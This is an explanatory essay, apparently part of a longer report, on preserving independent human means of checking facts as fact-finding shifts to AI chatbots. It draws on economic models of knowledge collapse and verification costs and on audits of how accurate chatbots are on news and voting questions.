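# Keeping independent means of checking facts as society delegates fact-finding to AI

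## What independent verification is and why correcting AI depends on it

Independent verification means checking a claim by a method that would not go wrong for the same reasons as the claim itself. Auditors do this when they count the stock in a warehouse instead of rereading the stock list, and election officials do it when they count paper ballots by hand after a machine count. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people and institutions now hand much of the work of finding, summarising and judging facts to AI systems, mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems make mistakes, as did the clerks and reference books that people relied on before. Correcting a mistake requires someone outside the system who can find it, establish what is true and get something done about it.

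### One wrong figure

Suppose a town council adopts a 180-page budget and posts an AI-written summary on its website. The budget sets aside £2.4 million for road repairs, but the figure in the summary is £4.2 million. The summary reads well, and nearly all its other figures are right.

Someone has to notice the error before it can be corrected. That will probably be a person who already had a number in mind, such as a reporter who sat through the budget meeting or a contractor who knows roughly what last year's work cost. A resident who reads only the summary has nothing to compare it with, and £4.2 million is a plausible sum to spend on roads. If nobody notices the error, people in the town will come to believe it.

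Next, someone has to establish the true figure, since the reporter may be misremembering. That person must open the adopted budget, find the right line, and know enough about council accounts to tell routine repairs from the money for a new bypass, which is listed on another page and might explain the gap. Asking the same AI system again is a poor substitute, because if it misread the table the first time, it may well misread it again for the same reason. Unless someone checks the budget, there is no way to tell which figure is right.

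The reporter has the right figure but does not control the council's website, so someone also needs the power to demand a correction. A councillor can raise the matter at a meeting, an auditor can insist on an answer, and a newspaper can embarrass the council into giving one. If nobody has this power or uses it, the website will keep showing £4.2 million, even though a few people know the figure is wrong.

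Finally, someone has to correct the error. Changing the figure on the page is easy, but the neighbourhood newsletter may have repeated it, and other AI systems may already be using the summary as a source. Next year's budget will contain the same table, so the error is likely to recur unless someone finds out why the system misread it. If only an outside supplier can alter the system, the council may accept that it was wrong and still be unable to fix more than the page.

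A correction requires all four steps to succeed, so it can be less reliable than any one of them. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, regardless of what happens at the others, the whole correction succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the time, or about two times in three. If one step always fails, strengthening another doesn't help. For example, a superb archive is no use if nobody suspects there is anything to look up.

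An AI system is correctable when people outside it can notice its errors, confirm them and get them fixed. This depends as much on where the system is used as on the software. The same summariser could be correctable in a town with a newspaper and a persistent auditor, but not in a town without them.

### The working vocabulary

Verification capacity is the people, records, instruments, money and legal powers available for checking claims. In the council's case it includes the reporter, the reporter's salary, the budget document and the auditor's right to demand papers. Maintaining this capacity costs money even when nothing is wrong. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is a Princeton report that grew out of a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists. It describes newsroom checking as requiring extra steps, specialised skill, databases and sometimes dedicated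 staff, which mostly only the largest and best-funded organisations can afford.

A primary record is a trace of an event, made at the time by someone or something other than the system being checked. Paper ballots, laboratory samples and court files are examples. Whether a document qualifies depends on what one is checking. The adopted budget is a primary record of what the council voted for. But if council staff had used the same AI system to compile the budget from the ledgers, the budget could not be used to check the system's sums, and the checker would need more basic records, such as invoices and bank statements. Checkers also need more basic evidence when sources may be fabricated. Schellmann and colleagues point out that the website, public record or voice on the phone that a reporter once checked against may now be fake, so establishing one fact means first establishing the facts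 that support it.

Ground truth is the set of established facts that people use to score an answer. It is what competent people conclude from the primary record, which is the evidence. For a line in a budget, the record and the ground truth are nearly the same, but working out the cause of a bridge collapse from the record can take years.

An independent check is one whose likely errors have different causes from the errors of the thing it checks. A council bookkeeper who reads the ledger is an independent check on the AI summary, even though the council pays for both. A second chatbot may not be, even if it comes from a rival company, because both may have learned from much the same text and make mistakes on the same tables. Researchers call the degree of this overlap error correlation. If a system and its checker each get one figure in twenty wrong, and their errors are unrelated, both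 will be wrong on one figure in 400. If they always err on the same figures, both will be wrong on one in twenty, and the check will make people more confident without catching any errors. Instruments can be independent checks too, as a thermometer is on a weather forecast.

Two more terms apply to institutions that buy their technology from outside, as the council did. In-house expertise is the technical skill of an institution's own staff, as opposed to that of its contractors or suppliers. An informed buyer (also "smart buyer" or "intelligent customer") is an institution that buys work from outside but keeps enough of that expertise to judge what it gets. A council with no accountant left can still pay for an AI summary, and even pay a second firm to review it, but it has no way of telling whether the summary or the review is any good.

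### Answers, systems and documents

People use the word "checking" for several jobs that need different tools, and success at one is easy to mistake for success at another.

Checking an answer means comparing one claim with the evidence for it, as the reporter did with the roads figure, and it settles only that claim.

Checking a system means asking it many questions with known answers and counting the errors. Suppose a supplier shows that its summariser gets 98% of figures right. That is useful to know before buying it, but a summary with 50 figures will still contain one wrong figure on average, and a reader can't tell from the score which one it is.

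The score also depends on somebody having established the ground truth without the system's help. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper about AI and misinformation, describes a circular problem. Developers of an AI system that flags false claims can't know that the flagged claims are really false unless they know the system's method is reliable, and they can't know the method is reliable unless they know the claims are really false. To break the circle, they need an independent way to establish one or the other.

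Expert consensus can supply only part of that access, according to the same paper. Science will almost certainly never revise some facts, such as that the Sun is a star, and checking whether a system gets these right is a limited test of it. But experts tend to reach firm agreement on the questions that are easiest to answer, so a good score on settled questions is weak evidence that a system will get the hard ones right. Developers can also test only a small sample of what a system does. The paper proposes treating AI as one more intermediary among many human ones, who contest each other's claims in public and so find mistakes that no test covered.

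How much this circle matters depends on the subject. It is hard to escape for disputed claims about, say, vaccine policy, where there may be no single document that settles the argument. It matters much less for the council's roads budget, because the accounts exist and anyone who can read them can check a claim in ten minutes. That is a strong reason to keep routine records in good order.

Authenticating a document or image means confirming that it is what it is presented as, which doesn't establish that its contents are true. Schellmann and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. An investigator may confirm that the photograph was not AI-generated or tampered with and still not know whether the object in it is a piece of an Iranian missile. To identify the object, reporters at the *New York Times* had to ask weapons experts.

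Much recent engineering effort has gone into authentication. Under the best-known standard, C2PA, the camera attaches a tamper-evident history to each picture, and editing software updates it. In practice, this history is easily lost. At one news organisation that pioneered the standard, the software that took in photographs at first stripped the history out, and after the vendor fixed that, the publishing system still removed it before publication. Even if everything worked and the council put a flawless digital signature on its budget summary, residents could be certain that the summary came from the council, but not that its £4.2 million figure for roads was correct.

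### Why people rely on others, and should

Nobody can do all this checking personally. Schellmann and colleagues note that people meet far more information in a day than they could verify, so they rely on quick signals such as search ranking or a professional-looking website. AI now makes these signals easy to fake. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that citizens depend on intermediaries to bring them scientific knowledge from experts, and that a theory of trust that leaves out those intermediaries misses how information travels.

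People can reasonably rely on information they haven't checked when somebody else checks it, even if they never see the check. They are right to trust their bank statements without auditing the bank, because somebody does audit the bank and can hold it to account if the books are wrong. Likewise, a resident can reasonably ask a chatbot about the council budget, provided that somebody in town still reads the budget. The question is therefore which checks must stay outside AI so that the rest of fact-finding can be delegated safely.

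Independent verification can still use AI. Schellmann and colleagues report that many newsrooms used AI and machine-learning tools to search the Epstein files, which were too large to read unaided. If a tool finds a page and a person then reads it, the check remains mostly independent, but not entirely, because the person will not see the pages that the tool missed.

On many tasks, AI systems are already more accurate than many of the people who would check them, and the gap is growing. A less accurate checker is still useful if it makes different mistakes from the system. A clerk who spots just half of an AI summariser's errors halves the number that remain, while a far more accurate checker with the same blind spots as the summariser removes none. However, the primary record has to settle any disagreement. If the clerk's opinion settles it instead, a weak checker will change correct figures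 to wrong ones, and the AI's greater accuracy becomes a good reason not to use that checker.

### How much people already delegate

The broadest measure is the number of users. On 2 November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier, as IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). This number overstates how much fact-finding people delegate to ChatGPT, since they also use it to draft letters, write code and make pictures.

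News is a narrower test. The Reuters Institute (2026) at Oxford based its annual *Digital News Report* on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year before. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, noted that in the same survey such use is not rising in Britain or the United States.

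People still delegate little of their news-finding to AI, but 33% of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess whether a news source is reliable, which delegates the checking as well as the finding. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is poor, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People seem to turn to AI to check sources where they trust human checkers least, or where those checkers work under the most pressure.

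In the survey, 4% of respondents across 27 markets say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, against 19% for search engines. But the 4% is a share of all respondents, and only 9% in those markets use chatbots for news. Among those users, somewhat under half say they always or often click through, though they may overstate how often they do. Chatbot users are also more likely than search users to say they click in order to verify. So some of these early users, who are unusually keen on news, still check sources. It is unknown whether the other 90% would do the same if they started using chatbots for news.

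Change has been much faster in mathematics, a field whose purpose is to establish what is true. Tara Abrishami of the research group Epoch AI reports in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* puts the share of biology preprints acknowledging language models at 17%.

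De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, examined all 152 new papers in two fields of mathematics from one week in September. Of these, 53 (35%) reported using AI for the mathematics itself, and another 8 for things like language or figures. Only 6 stated that their authors had used no AI. The remaining 85 had no statement either way, and De Bie suspects that actual use is higher than reported. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the direction of Abrishami's count.

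A disclosure of AI use means there is more to check, though someone may already have checked the result. AI makes papers easy to produce, but refereeing them still takes a lot of work, as the website Proofs and Prompts observes in *On AI Disclosures*, its introduction to a series of essays that includes Kretschmer (2026). De Bie's own survey is a small example of that work. De Bie wrote to each paper's authors by hand and had meant to continue for two weeks, but found this far more time-consuming than expected. Kretschmer, who argues that journals must require detailed disclosure, used a chatbot for "fact sourcing and checking" in the same essay and disclosed it.

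### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Different kinds of evidence are useful for studying different aspects of how societies lose, and sometimes regain, the ability to check facts. Researchers can use economic models to work out what could happen if people respond to incentives in a given way, but not whether people do respond that way. Tests of AI systems measure error rates and whether one system catches another's mistakes, but only on the questions the testers chose. Experiments on people can isolate a cause because the experimenter decides who gets the AI tool, but they rarely last longer than a few months, and skills may take years to fade.

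Evidence about the slow losses has to come from institutions. Public inquiries into accidents and closures use documents and sworn testimony to trace the mechanism in detail, but each covers one disaster. Because inquiries start from failure, they also provide little evidence about places that took the same shortcuts without a disaster. Statistical studies of many states or towns can estimate the size of the effect, but they reveal less about how it came about in any one place. Voting machines are a rarer case because officials removed an independent check and later restored it, and because computer scientists worked out an exact standard for what the check must achieve. That standard, software independence, requires that no undetected software error can cause an undetectable error in the result.

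Reports of caught AI errors are the most direct evidence of who catches them, but they have a large gap because errors that nobody notices go unreported.

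## Economic models of how the ability to check is lost

AI systems have not been in wide use long enough to show what decades of reliance on them would do to people's ability to check facts, so economists have tried to work it out with models. The most widely circulated model is in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They conclude that AI advice can improve people's decisions today and still leave everyone worse off later, because people stop renewing the knowledge they all draw on.

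### How good advice can wear away shared knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues split knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge, such as how council accounts work, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as whether the council plans to resurface a particular street, concerns one person's situation. A good decision needs both. In the model, context-specific knowledge is worthless on its own, much as a doctor who sees a patient's symptoms can do little without understanding the disease.

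People often acquire both kinds through the same effort. A resident who reads the council budget to find out about her street also learns how the council separates repairs from new building, and some of that reaches her neighbours. But she doesn't consider their benefit when deciding whether to read it. If an AI system tells her about the street, she has less reason to open the budget. She saves an evening and gets a good answer, but the people who would have learned from her lose out, as does anyone who was counting on a resident like her to notice that £4.2 million for roads looked wrong.

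The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error, so higher precision means smaller errors. X is the precision of shared knowledge, and Y is the precision of what a person knows about her own situation. An estimate counts as right if it lands within one unit of the truth. G(p) is the chance of that at precision p: 68% when p is 1, 84% when p is 2 and 92% when p is 3. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both estimates are right:

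chance of success = G(X) × G(Y)

What she knows about her own situation has three sources:

Y = prior knowledge + a × effort + A

Here a is how much she learns from a unit of effort, and A is the precision of the AI's advice. She adds effort until a little more would cost her more than it gains. The gain from one more unit is

a × G(X) × g(Y)

where g(Y) is the slope of G, or how much extra precision would improve her odds. The slope flattens as Y rises, so better advice makes her own effort less worthwhile. The gain also shrinks when X falls, because details are of less use to someone who doesn't understand the subject. Through this second link, a decline in shared knowledge can feed on itself.

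Each period, a new cohort of people inherits the shared knowledge, adds to it and passes it on:

1 / (next X) = 1 / (X + k × effort) + D

The factor k covers both how much general knowledge a person's effort produces and how many people pool what they learn. D is how much the world changes between periods, for example when new diseases appear or councils change how they keep accounts. Knowledge collapses in this model because it goes out of date, so the model is more relevant to fast-moving subjects than to stable ones such as geometry.

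### When decline becomes collapse

The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when its benefit falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. Acemoglu and colleagues put the threshold at an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% fall in the benefit cuts effort by about a third. This threshold comes from the case where very little shared knowledge is left. Maintaining a small stock X of knowledge takes effort proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, the effort people choose shrinks faster than the effort required as X falls, and the remaining stock is lost.

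Below 4, better advice reduces shared knowledge, but some survives at any finite level of accuracy. Above 4, a community settles at a high level of shared knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point. Otherwise, its shared knowledge falls towards zero. Better advice raises the tipping point, and past a certain accuracy the high level disappears, so shared knowledge falls towards zero in every community, however much it had at the start.

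The paper is purely theoretical, so the table illustrates it with invented numbers that don't come from the paper. The elasticity is 5, D is 0.25, prior knowledge and a are both 1, and k is 16,800 (large only because effort is tiny in these units). Without AI, the community settles at X = 3.

| Precision of AI advice (A) | Decisions right at first | General estimate right in the long run | Decisions right in the long run |
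|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 62.6% | 92% | 62.6% |
| 0.1 | 64.7% | 89% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 67.5% | 83% | 61.2% |
| 0.5 | 71.4% | 0% | 0% |

Slightly helpful advice leaves people slightly better off permanently. Advice with a precision of 0.25 helps more at first but eventually makes decisions worse. At a precision of 0.5, the share of right decisions rises from 63% to 71%, drops below 63% by the third period, reaches 49% after ten periods, and continues falling toward zero. Above a precision of about 0.44, knowledge has no level at which it can settle, and it collapses. Just below that threshold, people would still get the general estimate right about half the time in the long run. The model doesn't specify the length of a period, so it can't predict when these changes would happen.

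With an elasticity of 1 and the same starting point, advice with a precision of 0.5 would lower the general share only from 92% to 90%, and decisions would stay right 70% of the time. The two cases differ only in how people respond to the AI.

Nobody has measured that response. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critical appraisal of the model, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) call the elasticity of effort its pivotal unknown and expect it to vary widely. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, liability and reputations to keep them learning. Acemoglu and colleagues say that compulsory years of medical training make effort less elastic. An elasticity above 4 therefore seems unlikely for a hospital doctor. It seems more plausible for people who check things out of curiosity or annoyance, like the resident with the budget, because nothing obliges them to continue.

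Kallel and El Louadi propose estimating the elasticity from workplaces that adopt AI assistants at different times, by tracking how much their staff contribute to public documentation and shared repositories. They admit that the results would be hard to interpret. Falling activity on a site such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, may mean that people are reasoning less or that they now reason in private chats. Such a study would also measure the response over a few years at most, while the model depends on the long-run response.

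Another doubtful assumption is that people live for one period and never consider their own future skills, since someone who looks ahead might keep practising. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) tests this in a related model of a single worker's skill and finds that forward-looking workers put in more effort than short-sighted ones, but their effort still falls as AI assistance grows. The pessimistic result doesn't depend on one set of equations either. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Baumann and colleagues find that welfare can drop below its pre-AI level in a model where a generative system becomes less beneficial the more people use it.

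The assumption that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge is at least as doubtful. A patient can take the right pill without understanding the disease, and if an AI system supplies the understanding along with the prescription, decisions needn't get worse as people know less. But people would lose the ability to tell when the pill is wrong. The model can't represent that loss, because the people in it always know exactly how accurate their advice is. It therefore shows how a society could come to know less, but leaves out the harm from errors that nobody can notice any more.

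### Pooling, capping and machine-made knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues find one remedy that always helps, which is to pool more of what people learn. Doubling k in the illustration, such as by sharing knowledge among twice as many people, prevents the collapse at a precision of 0.5. The general estimate then settles at 76% and decisions at 59%, below the 63% people managed without AI. But the accuracy of advice that a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge, so each equal gain requires multiplying that number by the same factor.

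AI could do some of the pooling itself, as search engines already do. In an extension of the model, this slows the loss, but shared knowledge still vanishes as advice approaches perfection unless pooling also improves fast enough. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that if a system that aggregates people's beliefs updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data reliably improves learning across different environments. Replacing specialised local systems with a single global one also makes learning worse on at least one subject. The result that pooling always helps therefore applies to faithful pooling of human knowledge, not to every product that promises it.

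The more disputed remedy is to make AI less accurate on purpose. A regulator would first suppress personalised AI advice, so that people had to learn for themselves and shared knowledge recovered, and would then allow advice up to a permanent cap. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents both phases as necessary in general. In the paper itself, the first phase is unnecessary if enough shared knowledge remains. The paper also evaluates policies by their average results over an infinite future, which gives no weight to what people would lose during the first phase, however long it lasted.

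Kallel and El Louadi consider a general cap politically infeasible. No developer gains by making its own product less accurate, and a country that leads in AI has little interest in a treaty that limits it, although rules for single professions might work. Setting the cap would also be difficult, because a regulator aiming for the best accuracy would have to know the accuracy at which knowledge collapses, which depends on the unmeasured elasticity. With very extensive pooling and an elasticity of 5, the best accuracy in the model is 83% of that threshold. A cap also deliberately adds errors to the advice people receive, in the hope that they will keep enough knowledge to notice them. Pooling seems a much better option than a cap.

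Both remedies assume that only people can add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this the model's most vulnerable assumption and point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions are available to biologists everywhere. AI systems' 2026 proofs of long-open mathematical problems are an even clearer counterexample. AI may also help people share what they learn, for example by turning a doctor's notes on a hard case into a publishable report.

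Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to include "synthetic data", meaning information that AI generates without human effort. They consider it most promising where a machine can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. In this version, a steady inflow of such information keeps the shared stock of knowledge from falling to zero, but better AI advice still lowers the level at which it settles.

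Before AI, the people in the illustration add 9 units of precision to shared knowledge each period. With advice at 0.5, a machine contribution of 0.1 units per period stops the decline with the general estimate right 67% of the time and decisions right 52% of the time. A contribution of about 0.7 units, or 8% of what people used to add, brings decisions back to 63%. On these invented numbers, a modest contribution from AI cancels the long-run harm. The catastrophic version of the model looks weak for mathematics, and weaker than its title suggests for any field where AI makes real discoveries.

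The case for keeping human knowledge is stronger when people need it to check AI. General knowledge from an AI system can improve people's decisions, but they can't use it to check that system's advice independently, because the same mistakes may appear in both. A computer-checked proof avoids this problem because the checking program works separately from the system that found the proof. No equivalent program exists for most of what a council, a hospital or a newspaper needs to know.

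Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, suggests that people could supply the missing contribution instead. Everyone in the model is the same age and learns only for private gain, whereas real societies contain older people who have already learned their trade and now teach and correct others. AI advice doesn't remove their reason for doing so. Even a few of them would keep adding some knowledge to the shared stock, with the same mathematical effect as synthetic data. Robbins therefore proposes paying senior practitioners to audit AI output in their own fields, and objects to throttling AI, arguing that humans did not feed their young by "garbling the food supply to force children to forage". This remedy suits verification better than synthetic data does, because these practitioners formed their judgement over decades of work without the system they would be checking.

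### When doing a task becomes cheaper than checking it

Robbins's solution needs a steady supply of experienced people, and each of them has to start as a beginner. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask what happens to that supply when AI takes over the beginners' work. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) They begin with the price of checking, which the knowledge-collapse model leaves out, and compare two costs for every task:

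cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth shows / expert's experience

The first cost falls as companies buy computers and gather data. The second, the cost of checking, depends on the people and the task. A programmer learns almost at once whether code compiles, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was worth backing, and is liable for the result all that time. Experienced people can often foresee the outcome, which shortens the wait. But they also charge more, so checking becomes more expensive if their pay rises faster than their speed.

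AI takes over a task when automating it costs less than a worker's wage. People check the result only if checking costs less than they are willing to spend. Some tasks meet the first condition but not the second, so AI does them and nobody checks the results. A company may still automate these tasks because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm.

Catalini and colleagues sum up the danger as a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. This gap can be zero even when much of AI's work goes unchecked. If AI can do 60% of tasks and people can check 60%, the two sets may overlap by as little as 20% of all tasks, which would leave two-thirds of what AI does unchecked. Their other measure, the share of tasks that AI can do affordably and people can also check affordably, avoids this problem.

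Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen, but that prediction depends heavily on which quantities they allow to grow. In their equations, more computing power lowers the cost of automation but has no direct effect on the cost of human checking. In practice, computing can make checking cheaper too, as when a search tool takes a clerk straight to the right page of a 180-page budget. They accept this and list tools for inspecting AI behaviour among the forces that could close the gap. Their model therefore shows that the outcome depends on how fast each cost falls, but it doesn't establish which will fall faster.

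Its most useful part concerns where checkers come from. In what they call the Missing Junior Loop, experience is a stock that practice builds up and time wears down:

change in experience = r × education^γ × practice^(1−γ) − d × experience

Here r is how fast people learn, d is how fast experience fades or leaves with retiring staff, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of formal education relative to practice. Because the model multiplies education and practice together, education can't make up for having no practice. Practice includes real junior work and simulated work, which counts for less if the simulation is crude.

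Suppose, again with invented numbers, that education and practice matter equally, that AI removes three-quarters of junior work, and that nothing replaces it. Experience then eventually halves, which doubles the cost of checking if wages stay the same. But if experience fades at 5% a year, half of that loss takes about 14 years to appear. Meanwhile, the company saves on junior salaries from the first month, and its senior staff still catch errors. This can happen even if nobody is careless, because one employer would pay for the training and another might get the benefit.

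As evidence that the loop has begun to break, Catalini and colleagues cite a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by a relative 16%. The fall was concentrated where AI replaces work, while employment held steady or grew where AI supports the worker's judgement. The finding only covers jobs, and the idea that fewer junior jobs lead to worse checkers is still theory.

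The damage also might not show up in job counts. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who learn unwritten skills by working beside experts. In this model, automating entry-level tasks can slow growth by moving novices away from the best experts, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. Technology that lets more novices learn from the best experts has the opposite effect, so the result depends on how employers reorganise the work.

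Catalini and colleagues call their second mechanism the Codifier's Curse. Whenever an expert corrects an AI system, the correction can become training data, which slightly reduces the need for that expert. An expert who refuses to take part gains nothing, because a rival will accept the fee. Training on corrections reduces errors at first, but the errors that remain will mainly be ones the expert doesn't catch, so the expert becomes a weaker check on the system each year without losing any skill.

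Companies that run short of experts will be tempted to let AI do the checking, which gets cheaper as computing does. The model then multiplies the rate at which AI drifts from what people want by a large assumed penalty for shared blind spots. But the true size of this penalty depends on how correlated the errors of the AI being checked and the AI checking it are, which researchers can measure.

### When claims outrun the checkers

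In science, the shortage of checkers is already familiar to anyone who edits a journal. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model a journal or conference that receives claims faster than reviewers can test them. Verification pressure is the number of claims times the cost of checking one, divided by the reviewers' capacity. At a pressure of 1 or less, reviewers check everything. At a pressure of 4 they check a quarter of the claims, and judge the rest by signals such as polish and benchmark scores. The correlation between a paper's score and its true worth is then

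1 / √(1 + (share unchecked)² × noise)

where noise is the variance of the errors in those signals relative to the real variation in quality. If noise is 0.1, the correlation is still 0.97 with three-quarters of papers unchecked, so the journal looks healthy. Its authors, however, may already have stopped trying to be right. They abandon that effort once the share unchecked, multiplied by the payoff from polish, exceeds what the first bit of honest work would earn them, and this condition doesn't depend on how accurate the scores currently are. AI pushes towards it from two directions, by producing more papers and by making polish cheap.

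You et al. describe this collapse as inevitable if checking capacity stays fixed while claims multiply and imitation gets easier, and they want AI to run checks instead of imitating reviewers' scores. But authors in their model risk very little, because an author whose weak paper is checked loses the reward for polish and faces no further penalty. If failing a check also led to a retraction or a lost grant, checking one paper in four at random could be enough to keep most authors honest. That only works if authors can't predict which papers reviewers will check and reviewers can still recognise a false result.

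## Tests of AI systems as fact-finders and as checkers of one another

Whether a second AI system can check the first depends on how often AI answers are wrong and how often different systems are wrong on the same questions. Researchers have measured both, though mostly on models that are now old.

### How accurate AI answers are

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest audits of AI news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a missing source or one that didn't support the claim, which affected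 31% of answers. Significant errors of fact or quotation affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three, mainly because of its sourcing.

The share of answers with serious factual errors was thus less than half the headline figure. But bad sourcing matters for verification too, because a reader who follows a wrong link can't reach the evidence. The assistants did worst on facts that had changed recently. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. In late May 2025, more than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all produced answers naming him as the current pope, and Copilot's answer also included the date of his death.

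The graders had a stake in the result, since they worked for broadcasters that want AI companies to treat their material better. Each question also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder. The systems tested are now old (ChatGPT was running GPT-4o), and they were already improving at the time. The share of BBC-graded answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. That may understate the progress, because the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants in the earlier round.

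The EBU doesn't seem to have repeated the audit in 2026. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page by DW, one of the participating broadcasters, mentions that members wanted to continue it on a rolling basis. But the 2025 figures were still in use in July 2026, for example in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

The company Forum AI tested newer models by putting 3,136 prompts to four chatbots, and reports in *Introducing NewsBench* that about 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. However, AI judges graded the answers, and they agreed with human experts only 86% of the time. If they disagree with experts that often about factual errors, ChatGPT's 9% could be well off, because it is smaller than the judges' 14% disagreement rate.

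A study of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections found that in October 2026, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

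Staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and people graded the answers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and that none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. But the chatbots presented old figures as current, and sometimes applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it.

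These audits can't be combined into one error rate or a trend, because each used its own questions and its own definition of an error. They also mostly don't compare AI systems with what people would have used instead. Working with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, Huo (2026) made that comparison for NPR in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. The chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and passed them on less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A year earlier, NewsGuard (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time on controversial news topics.

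### Being right once and being right every time

Most tests ask each question once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models answer easy questions that they are able to answer. It uses 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's performance at its best and its consistent performance ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

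Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one recent model had already got wrong, so these rates don't apply to easy questions in general. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which makes the results less worrying for someone who only wants text summarised. Still, if a council tests a summariser on one budget and finds no mistakes, that is weaker evidence than it might think that the summariser will get next year's budget right.

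The top five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so their failures were mostly slips on things they could do. Repeating a question would therefore often produce a different answer and alert the user to a problem, although repetition can't expose a mistake that the system makes every time.

### The case for doing without an outside check

The case for full delegation is strongest where AI is already much better than the people who would check it. An example would be a diagnostic system that names the right disease in 83% of hard cases, compared with 36% for a generalist physician.

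In 1,000 of the hard cases, the system would get 830 right and 170 wrong. If the physician's errors are independent of the system's, the physician would have the right answer in about 61 of those 170, but would also reject the system's correct diagnosis in about 531 cases. Letting the physician decide would cut accuracy from 83% to 36%. If each disagreement led to a decisive test instead, up to 701 cases would need one, which isn't far short of testing everyone. A second AI system would be a quicker and cheaper checker than the physician, and might be more accurate. On these numbers, a hospital that stopped asking generalists to approve the system's hard diagnoses would lose little and might save lives.

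A system's being more accurate than physicians is a reason to stop using their opinions to check it, but it still needs an outside check. Its makers can calculate a figure such as 83% only if they know the patients' real diagnoses from some other source. If hospitals stopped doing the biopsies, autopsies and follow-up that establish those diagnoses, nobody could work out next year's figure or know whether an update had made the system worse.

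A high average score can also hide subjects on which a system does poorly, and a widely used system repeats its mistakes wherever it is used. A physician who is wrong about one disease harms only their own patients. If a thousand hospitals use a system that is wrong about that disease, all of them will misdiagnose it in the same way, and none will look unusual compared with the others.

Checking a random sample of answers is enough to estimate an error rate, and election auditors have worked out how large such samples need to be. The hospital does not have to do the checking itself, since AI companies already give some outside evaluators access to their systems. The sample has to be compared with something other than another AI's answers, unless that AI makes different mistakes from the one being checked.

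### Whether different AI systems make different mistakes

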